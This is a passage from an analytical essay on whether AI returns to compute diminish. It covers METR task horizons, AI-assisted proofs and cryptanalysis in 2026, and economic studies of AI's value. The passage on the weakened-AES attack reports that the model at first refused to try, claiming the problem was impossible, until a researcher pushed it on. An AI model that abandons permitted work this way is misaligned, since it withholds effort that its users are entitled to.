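H ∝ C^0.15.

With an elasticity of 0.15, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks only about 1.4 times as long, and doubling the length takes about 100 times the compute (or 90 times with the unrounded elasticity). With an elasticity of 0.45, ten times the compute allows tasks 2.8 times as long, and doubling the length takes 4.7 times the compute.

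The lower figure is probably too pessimistic. Loss is an average over every token, and many tokens hardly affect the result, such as a choice between two equally good words. The errors that ruin a task may become rarer much faster than the average loss falls. Better models may also repair more of their mistakes, which the step formula doesn't include. And GPT-5's pattern of results suggests that many failures on METR's tasks don't come from accumulated slips.

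On either estimate, returns to compute are diminishing, even though task length grows exponentially over time. If compute grows fivefold a year, an elasticity of 0.15 is enough for task length to double every 2.9 years with no change in algorithms. Sinha and colleagues are right that shrinking gains in step accuracy can hide exponential growth in length. But the exponential growth they cite is over time, so it doesn't show that diminishing returns to compute are an illusion. Whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on how much more a longer task is worth.

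Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They found that a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old compute trend continued. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach 80% later than 50%, so more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

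Those dates already look late. Starting from a working week in November 2026, two more doublings at the recent pace would bring the horizon to about a month by the middle of 2027. This doesn't refute the claim about slowdowns, since the forecast slowdown hasn't begun. The forecast depends more on the assumption that only compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms. If the work of researchers, human or AI, also matters, algorithms could keep improving quickly after growth in compute slowed. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes a runaway improvement in software alone.

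### How reliable the horizons are

Many of the human times for long tasks are guesses. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Across the whole suite, 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement. This makes the results for the best models imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Few tasks were long enough to distinguish the strongest models from one another.

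The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. Even occasional failures on easy tasks make a logistic curve too shallow. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Such errors distort the horizons more than their growth rate. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the ratio between any two horizons is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor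 of 2.3 in either direction.

This is reassuring about the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon is growing faster than the chart shows. This kind of error doesn't cancel out when calculating elasticities. If recorded time were proportional to true time raised to the power 0.9, every elasticity would come out 10% too low, and an estimate of 0.45 would really be 0.5.

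*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. Suppose a suite has ten tasks for every doubling of task length, and a model solves every task up to a certain length and none longer. Solving ten more tasks then doubles the model's horizon. If each new model solves ten more tasks than the last, the horizon grows exponentially even though the number of solved tasks grows linearly.

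The arithmetic is correct, and the time horizon is close to an exponentiated test score. But the fit doesn't use the models' release dates, so it can't create a steady trend. If new models solved 20 more tasks one year and none the next, the chart would show it. Exponentiating is also justified here in a way it isn't for IQ, because the longest tasks in the suite take people many times longer than the shortest ones.

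A more serious problem is that equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relation from the data, and their version better predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Difficulty rises roughly linearly over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

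They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result means that the elasticity could vary along the scale, though it is still meaningful, since an hour is twice as long as half an hour. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a slightly better model can handle much longer tasks, so the return to compute will look high. GPT-4o, which came out in the same year as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, had a horizon of about 6 minutes. If the larger models in those two families had similar horizons, the estimate of 0.45 may be too high for models that now work on tasks lasting days.

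All these disputes concern METR's own tasks, and ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

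Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam estimated these models' horizons from Epoch AI's capability index instead of using horizons measured by METR. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its horizon considerably. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

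A constant gap between METR's tasks and office work, even a 40-fold one, would not change the elasticity. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the return to compute is lower on everyday work than on METR's tasks, so an elasticity measured on one can't be used for the other.

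## Measuring performance by discoveries

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. This can't work for a problem nobody has solved, as was true of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, from 1859 until November 2026. For such problems, the output can be the chance that one attempt succeeds, or the number of problems solved. Like task length, both have a true zero and can rise a thousandfold while an ordinary test score hardly changes.

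### Tiny chances and ordinary test scores

The logistic model behind Ho and colleagues' capability index explains how this can happen. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are e^(ability − difficulty), so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on every problem. If a problem's difficulty equals the AI's ability, the extra unit raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. If the difficulty exceeds the AI's ability by 14 units, the extra unit raises the chance from 0.8 in a million to 2.3 in a million, which is also a factor of about 2.7 but too small an increase to see on a chart of percentages.

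Suppose a model answers 95% of the equally difficult questions on an ordinary test and has a one-in-a-million chance of solving an old problem on each attempt. Each row of the table adds 2.3 units of ability, which multiplies the odds of success on both the test questions and the old problem by ten.

| Ability added | Score on the ordinary test | Expected attempts to solve the old problem |
|---|---|---|
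| 0 | 95% | 1,000,000 |
| 2.3 | 99.5% | about 100,000 |
| 4.6 | 99.95% | about 10,000 |
| 6.9 | 99.995% | about 1,000 |
| 9.2 | 99.9995% | about 100 |

The test score rises by only 5 points, and 4.5 of them come in the first step. The error rate falls about 10,000-fold, as does the expected number of attempts, but a test of normal length is too short to show this. With 1,000 questions, the model would make about five mistakes in the second row and usually none from the third row down.

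This doesn't mean that returns to hardware are increasing. If each doubling of hardware adds u units of ability, it multiplies a tiny chance of success by e^u, so the chance follows a power law in hardware with elasticity u / ln 2. Running two copies of the old system doubles a tiny chance, so a single system with twice the hardware has a better chance than two copies only if u is more than ln 2, or about 0.69. If u is exactly ln 2, cutting the expected number of attempts from a million to a hundred takes 10,000 times the hardware, and running 10,000 copies of the old system would do as well.

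Ho and colleagues estimated that ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. That multiplies a tiny chance of solving a problem by only 1.5 if the problem's slope is 1, and by about 10 if the slope is 6. Estimating the slope requires results from many models of different ability, and a famous open problem provides almost none until a model solves it.

The shape of the tail is also an assumption. Some test designers use a bell curve instead of the logistic formula, and the two are nearly indistinguishable in the middle of the range. But an improvement that raises the chance of solving a medium-difficulty problem from 50% to 84% multiplies a one-in-a-million chance by about 5.3 under the logistic curve and by almost 90 under the bell curve. Scores on ordinary questions don't show which curve is right, so they are a weak basis for predicting how soon a model will solve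 a famous problem.

### When many weaker attempts are enough

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, then a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three million have a 95% chance. So a weak model can replace a strong one if it can make enough attempts. This works only if the weak model has a nonzero chance of solving that particular problem, which a positive average success rate across problems doesn't guarantee.

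A model that averages 1% on 100 problems might have a 1% chance on each, in which case 300 attempts per problem would solve about 95 of them. Or it might always solve one problem and never solve the other 99, and then 300 attempts at each would still solve just one. Kelly and colleagues found a good deal of the second pattern, with models failing the same easy question on every run.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks, provides some evidence on harder problems. Before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted it, the best single score was 19%, or 9 of the 48 problems in use, while all the models tested had together solved 13. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, one run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15: 11 of those 13, plus 4 that no model had solved before. Pooling the weaker models' attempts had therefore nearly matched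 GPT-5.2 Pro's total but missed these four problems, though more attempts might have solved some of them.

Checking matters as much as the number of attempts. A million attempts are useless if nobody can tell which one is right. If people or software can check each stage of a solution, that can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

Suppose a proof has six stages and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If it has to start again after every failure, it needs a million attempts on average, because 0.1^6 is one in a million. If it can check each stage and keep the ones that work, it needs about 10 attempts per stage, or 60 in all. A better model with a 46% chance at each stage would need about 100 complete attempts without checking, or about 13 single-stage attempts with checking. Checking therefore cuts the better model's advantage from about 10,000-fold to less than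 5-fold.

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check proofs written in the programming language Lean. Somebody still has to divide the problem into the right stages, which may be the hardest part of solving a famous problem.

### How much human researchers differ

The same multiplication may explain why some people make far more discoveries than others. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, counted scientists' publications and found that some scientists published at least 50 times as fast as others in the same kind of laboratory. The logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve, so the rates themselves were highly skewed.

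Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight abilities, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output is the product of all eight, a scientist who is 50% better at each would publish about 26 times as many papers (1.5^8), although a test of any one ability would show only a 50% difference.

He also found that scientists had to publish 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more, which implies that pay had an elasticity of only about 0.24 to 0.36 with respect to publications. The same scientists would have looked much more alike if compared by salary.

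The skewed distribution fits Shockley's explanation but doesn't establish it, since he didn't measure the eight abilities. Early success brings money, assistants and better equipment, which lead to more papers and could produce a similar distribution among people of equal ability. Heads of laboratories also often put their names on other people's work, and a publication doesn't necessarily contain much of a discovery.

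The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has better evidence on ability. It gave the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to children of about 13. Children who would all have scored close to full marks on a school test got widely different SAT scores.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 participants from the top 1% for more than 25 years. At each level of highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), the people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This counts against the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold.

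Big achievements were uncommon even in this group. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014), Lubinski, Benbow and Kell reported that 1,650 participants in the top 1% had 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents between them, or about 0.4 patents each.

A child's score may partly reflect parents, schooling or a strong interest in mathematics, all of which could lead to patents in other ways. Comparing people with the same level of degree doesn't remove these influences. SAT points also have no natural zero, so the study can't give an elasticity. Most importantly, both bodies of evidence compare different people, whereas measuring a return to hardware requires giving the same mind more resources.

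### The discoveries of 2026

AI systems have now made enough discoveries that we can examine them directly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to confirm a website's identity. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

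A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography supervised the work, mostly as a project manager. One of the agents (copies of the model working on their own) rejected the key idea as infeasible. A second agent found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The extra attempt clearly led to a discovery that a single attempt would have missed.

Even the size of this discovery depends on the scale used to measure it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. That is a 41% drop in bits, the usual unit of key strength, but the number of operations fell by a factor of 67 million.

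Anthropic spent about as much on a second attack, against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one, but still completely impractical. At first the model wouldn't try, on the grounds that the problem was impossible. The researcher then sent a message saying that the models needed plenty of prompting because they tended to give up, which led the model to redesign its set-up and search for new ideas. Without that message, more compute might have achieved nothing, so the return to compute depended on the instructions as well as the model.

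The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted every step. Expert forecasters had recently given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

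Earlier attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis had failed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove it and produced only a related result. In September, OpenAI had an internal model attempt all six Millennium problems that were still open. It solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion, but not the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI published a partial result that confined the unknown zeros of Riemann's function to a narrower strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes this result as the first of its kind.

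If the metric is whether a model has solved the problem, the sequence from August to November is 0, 0, 0, 1. This may not reflect a sudden jump in the return to compute, because the models and the people also changed over those months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

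In December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An internal model constructed a space that can be matched continuously but not smoothly with an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes exactly one. The article gives neither the model's name nor the compute it used.

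The table also includes two other sets of results from OpenAI, because more information is available about their compute.

| Discovery | Published compute | Published benchmark gain for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack (July) | 60 hours, about $100,000 | None; the cryptography scores are for a later version |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | 88 hours, about 130 billion output tokens | No figure, only that it is much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra |
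| 372 open problems (October) | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | No figure |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | No figure | No figure |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture (December) | No figure | No figure |

None of these rows can be used to calculate a return to hardware. Calculating one requires results from the same model on the same problems with at least two amounts of compute, and each row has at most one amount.

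CryptanalysisBench, the benchmark for HAWK, comes closest to being useful. It has 191 code-breaking tasks, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in its harder tier. The test included Mythos 5, an update of the model that attacked HAWK. Even a score for the original model would measure only its ability, not how much of that ability came from hardware.

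The Navier–Stokes effort has the most detailed figures. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that it grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000. Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. These figures don't show that 10,000 agents could do what 100 could not, because the 100 agents didn't have the same total working time and OpenAI ran the effort only once.

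In October, by contrast, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. So a mathematical discovery in the autumn of 2026 cost from hundreds of dollars to millions, depending on the problem.

The October average may also leave out most of the time the model spent. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, and Leech and colleagues report that 63% of these were full solutions. If the model also spent three hours on each failure, it took about 32 hours per published result and 51 hours per full solution.

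This set of problems could nevertheless provide the missing measurement. OpenAI could run the same model on all 4,000 again with twice the compute per problem and count the solutions. If the count rose from 372 to 500, for example, the elasticity would be log(500/372) / log 2, or about 0.43. Because the set contains so many problems of varying difficulty, the result would depend much less on luck than a result from a single famous problem.

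### The case for diminishing returns

François Chollet, whose comparison of intelligence to a ball becoming rounder appears above, states his view more precisely in tweets that Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". An engine's efficiency is a similar ratio, because it is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful work and can't exceed 100%. Chollet accepts that clever people aren't quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from their tools.

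In the logistic model, a limit on intelligence would be a ceiling on ability. A problem far above the ceiling would stay almost impossible however much hardware a system had, unless the system made a huge number of attempts. The 2026 results show that AI could go beyond what mathematicians had managed, but they don't refute Chollet, because ten thousand agents working for 88 hours have an advantage in speed and numbers, which he doesn't count as intelligence. This distinction hardly matters for returns to hardware. More hardware also increases speed and numbers, and a proof is worth the same whether it came from those or from greater intelligence.

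A stronger argument for diminishing returns is that discovery usually takes more than thinking. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some for machines and some for people, which all have to be done for research to advance. Benjamin Jones is an economist at Northwestern University. His model asks how much faster research progresses, on a fixed budget, if machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. With his central assumption about bottlenecks,

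speed-up = 1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/√λ))²,

where s is the share of the research budget that goes on machines.

Jones takes s to be about a third, based on figures for research spending. Infinitely productive machines would then speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If AI does just half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

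The returns to hardware diminish quickly as a result. In the steepest case of the earlier IQ example, each doubling of hardware makes a system ten times as productive. If that gain applies to all the machines' tasks, research becomes 1.68 times as fast after one doubling, 2.04 times after two and 2.18 times after three. Even the first doubling falls short of the break-even multiple of 2, and the third adds only 7%.

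AI can loosen these limits by taking over more of the work, and the share of tasks it can do matters far more than how well it does them. In Jones's model, extremely productive AI could make progress up to 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and up to 225 times as fast if it took over more than 90%.

The answer depends on how much slow tasks hold back the rest. Jones cites his earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated this for hundreds of fields and found a median close to the value he assumes. But that study compared teams of people, and bottlenecks between people and machines may differ. He also points out that a computer can now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast.

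Jones makes an exception for fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. The most striking discoveries of 2026 come from mathematics and cryptography, as his model would predict if AI became extremely good at thinking. They are poor evidence about drug development, where experiments take up much of the time and money.

Even in mathematics and cryptography, checking can take longer than discovery. Mythos Preview found the attack on weakened AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key. Extra hardware will therefore speed up discovery most where a program can do the checking.

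### What a count of discoveries leaves out

Measuring performance by discoveries requires a rule for what counts as one. The October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. The disproof of the Poincaré conjecture could reasonably count as one discovery, although it came with six papers, which also cover families of exotic spheres. Counting papers in one month and problems in the next could create a false trend.

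Counting also gives a minor result the same weight as a famous one. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the October results important enough for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Weighting results by importance would help but would bring back the problem of an arbitrary scale, because there is no natural unit for measuring how many ordinary theorems equal one of those three.

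A proof can also settle a question without explaining the answer. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, says they prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or new connections. No readable version of Alpöge's proof exists yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may still extract new ideas from the proof, but a count made in November 2026 can't include them.

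The value of a discovery also depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited for it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the AI proof brought the answer forward by very little. If it isn't, the answer might otherwise have taken decades, since Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Counting discoveries misses this difference, because the AI proof counts as one either way.

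Some discoveries matter mainly because of what they prevent. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack didn't damage any working system, and the people who would have relied on the scheme will probably never notice. If the flaw had been found ten years after HAWK became a standard, replacing it could have been very expensive.

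## Measuring performance by economic value

Money is a common unit for discoveries of different importance, and like task length it has a true zero. But the economic value of an AI system can mean what customers pay, what the seller keeps or what everyone gains, and these can change quite differently when hardware doubles.

### Why value can rise faster than ability

Economists have described several mechanisms that could make value rise much faster than a test score, as Altman claims it does. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer studied products that need many steps, where one bad step can ruin the whole. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, if a product worth V needs n steps that each succeed with probability q, its expected value is V × q^n.

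If a product takes 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step is 90% reliable, 12% of products succeed. At 95% reliability, 36% succeed, so a gain of 5 points triples the value. At 99%, 82% succeed, and perfect reliability would raise the value by only another 22%.

The returns to hardware therefore depend on where a system is on this curve. Let ε be the error rate at each step, and suppose it falls as C^−a, where C is compute. Differentiating the logarithm of (1 − ε)^n gives

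elasticity of value = a × n × ε / (1 − ε).

If a is 0.15, as it is for reducible loss, and the product has many steps, this is above 1 only while fewer than about one product in 800 succeeds. If a is 0.45, the limit is about one in nine. So O-ring production can bring increasing returns, but mainly while most of the system's attempts still fail.

Those figures apply only if AI does every step. If it does one step of ten, raising its reliability from 80% to 90% raises the product's expected value by only an eighth. The dollar gain is larger when the other steps are more reliable. For a product worth $1 million, it is about $91,000 if the other nine steps are each 99% reliable, and $13,000 if they are each 80% reliable.

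Sherwin Rosen described a different mechanism in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Slightly more talent can bring a far larger income when one performer can serve a huge audience at little extra cost and a worse performance is a poor substitute for a better one. Suppose one AI model saves each of 10 million customers $100, a rival model saves them $98, and both cost $1 per customer to run. If the rival's owner charges $1, the better model's owner can charge just under $3, win every customer and make almost $20 million in profit.

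The model that is 2% better has taken the whole market, although its work is worth only 2% more than the rival model's would have been. If the rival's owner buys more hardware and catches up, the profit disappears. In a superstar market, a company's return to hardware depends on how much hardware its competitors buy.

The actual market only partly fits this description. A lead may be very profitable, but it doesn't last long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses usage on Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use AI models. No model led in every kind of use, and the most popular one usually kept its place for only a few months. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in traffic data from the software company Vercel.

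Epoch AI describes a third mechanism, which doesn't require beating anyone. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and make two assumptions:

- For a given model, doubling I doubles output, because the owner can run twice as many copies.
- Multiplying T by x saves as much as multiplying I by x^c would add, so the two kinds of compute can replace each other.

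Together they imply that

output = k × I × T^c,

where k is a constant. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's rough estimate is that c is around 1, which makes the factor 4. Twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, and twice the training compute makes each copy twice as efficient.

Any c above zero gives increasing returns. Even a c of 0.15 would make output grow 2.2-fold. Employers can't get this benefit from people, because training one employee for longer doesn't improve all the others.

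Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument has limits. Developers can usually trade one kind of compute for the other over only a few orders of magnitude, and any product takes some minimum amount of compute to make, so the increasing returns must eventually end. A six-week half-life also gives the owner less time to spread the cost of training over many uses. Most importantly for revenue, the calculation assumes that prices stay the same no matter how much the copies produce.

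### Falling prices and models that are good enough

Sellers usually have to cut prices to sell much more. How far they must cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which sales rise for a 1% cut in price. If e is constant, revenue is proportional to output raised to the power 1 − 1/e.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that e is just above 1. If e is 1.1, the power is 0.09, so the fourfold output in Epoch AI's example would bring in only 13% more revenue. If e is exactly 1, revenue wouldn't grow at all, even though users would have four times the output.

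The estimate comes from daily changes in the prices that different providers charge for the same model. Some of the response is customers switching providers, so total demand probably responds less. Over several years it may respond more, because developers need time to build products around cheap AI. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew 46-fold in the year to November 2026, from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. Falling prices don't explain all of this growth, because agents were also becoming useful over the same months, and their share of the traffic rose from 19% to 79%.

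Demand for better models can run out even while demand for AI keeps growing. The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that market leaders eventually overshoot, offering more performance than most customers will pay for. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tested this idea using about six weeks of OpenRouter data. Roughly 80% of the traffic went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more.

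Traffic share doesn't measure spending, so this is weaker evidence of saturation than it looks. If the cheap models averaged 20 cents per million tokens, the 3.3% would bring in as much money as the 80%. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, Anthropic's share of tokens falls from 71% in back-office work to 7% in consumer products, but its share of spending falls much less. Vercel's explanation is that revenue concentrates where the answer has to be right, as Kremer's theory would predict.

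Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. The same gain in ability can therefore be worth a lot in one market and nothing in another.

### An experiment with consultants, analysts and managers

The people who use a model can also limit its value. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how much professionals benefit from better models, in a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They had to earn more than $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening.

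Each participant did one of three tasks from their profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. The tasks included correcting a report on whether to open a textile factory in Greece, analysing a statistical test and comparing suppliers' contracts. Some participants worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 language models through a plain text chat. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

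Merali reports that AI raised base earnings by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, and total earnings including bonuses by 146%. AI also raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9.

The percentage increases in earnings depend heavily on the baseline. In Merali's tables, average base earnings, unadjusted for profession and task, rose 50%, from $0.98 a minute without AI to $1.47 with it. Unadjusted total earnings rose 71%. The larger percentages divide the gain by the constant term of an adjusted regression. That constant appears to describe one reference task rather than the average person working without AI.

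The average task took 26.7 minutes without AI and 25.0 minutes with it, a 6% reduction that could easily be due to chance. The 50% rise in average earnings per minute is possible even though base pay was fixed, because averaging each person's rate gives the fastest people most of the weight. Suppose two people each earn $15 for a task, one in 10 minutes and the other in 50, and AI changes their times to 5 and 52 minutes. Average earnings per minute rise by 83%, but total time, which matters to an employer who pays by the hour, falls by 5%.

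Merali then compared the models by release date and by training compute. Grades in the table are for the analytical tasks only.

| Output | Input | Curve | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Release date | Exponential | 8% less per year |
| Base earnings per minute | Release date | Straight line | $0.019 more per month |
| Total earnings per minute | Release date | Straight line | $0.037 more per month |
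| Time per task | Training compute | Power law | About 6% less for ten times the compute |
| Grade of the AI's own answer | Training compute | Logarithmic | 0.51 points more for ten times the compute |
| Grade of a person using AI | Training compute | Flat | About 4.35 whatever the compute |

The experiment couldn't establish that each of the curves Merali fitted is the right one. Base earnings per minute are $15 divided by time, so if time falls exponentially, earnings should rise exponentially, not in a straight line. The results are too noisy to distinguish an exponential rise from a straight line.

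The power law for time implies that the elasticity of speed with respect to training compute is only 0.026, so doubling compute makes people about 1.8% faster. This estimate of the return to hardware is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more for each tenfold increase in compute, so the experiment didn't clearly detect any effect of compute on speed.

A 1.8% gain could still be worth buying because developers train a model only once and many people can then use it. If 10 million people each used it for 500 hours a year and their time cost $50 an hour, saving 1.8% of that time would be worth $4.5 billion a year. For a company that trained a model for 100 employees, the same gain would be worth $45,000 a year at the same usage and hourly cost.

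Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain in speed to compute and 44% to better algorithms. Merali calculated compute's share by multiplying the effect of compute by its growth of about sixfold a year, then attributed the rest of the gain to algorithms. The effect of compute is so uncertain that compute's share could be anywhere from below 0% to above 100%.

The subtraction also compares trends from different groups of people. The trend by release date includes people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, while the trend by compute includes only AI users. Part of the apparent yearly progress may therefore be the benefit of having any AI at all. The grades suggest this matters. On analytical tasks, they rise clearly with release date when people without AI are included, but they don't rise with compute among AI users alone.

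AI helped much less with what Merali calls agentic tasks than with analytical ones. Agentic tasks need several actions with other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI added $0.34 a minute to total earnings on agentic tasks and $1.58 on analytical ones. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by 4.8% on agentic tasks, which could be chance, and by 10.7% on analytical ones. The models couldn't use the software themselves, so these results are little evidence about agents in 2026. The estimates for compute are weak for both kinds of task, so they don't show the same contrast.

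The most important result may be that people made the strongest models' answers worse. When Merali submitted the models' own answers to the analytical tasks, the best averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people who used the strongest models handed in work that averaged only about 4.3. The quality of the models' own answers rose logarithmically with compute, while the quality of the finished work showed no measurable improvement. An employer could have got more from the same hardware by telling people when to submit a model's answer unchanged.

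Merali combined the 81% gain in earnings per minute with the 8% yearly trend and estimated that AI would raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The same formula gives about 14% with the unadjusted 50% and 7% with the change in average time, so the choice of productivity measure alone changes the forecast almost threefold.

### Workers' judgments of ordinary tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined what AI can do without a person's help. It collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models. The more than 6,000 tasks were all at least partly text-based and came from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. People with experience of the work rated each result from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept it without changes.

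Across all models, 60% of the results were at least minimally acceptable, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates were only slightly lower on longer tasks, falling by about 7 percentage points when a task would take a person ten times as long.

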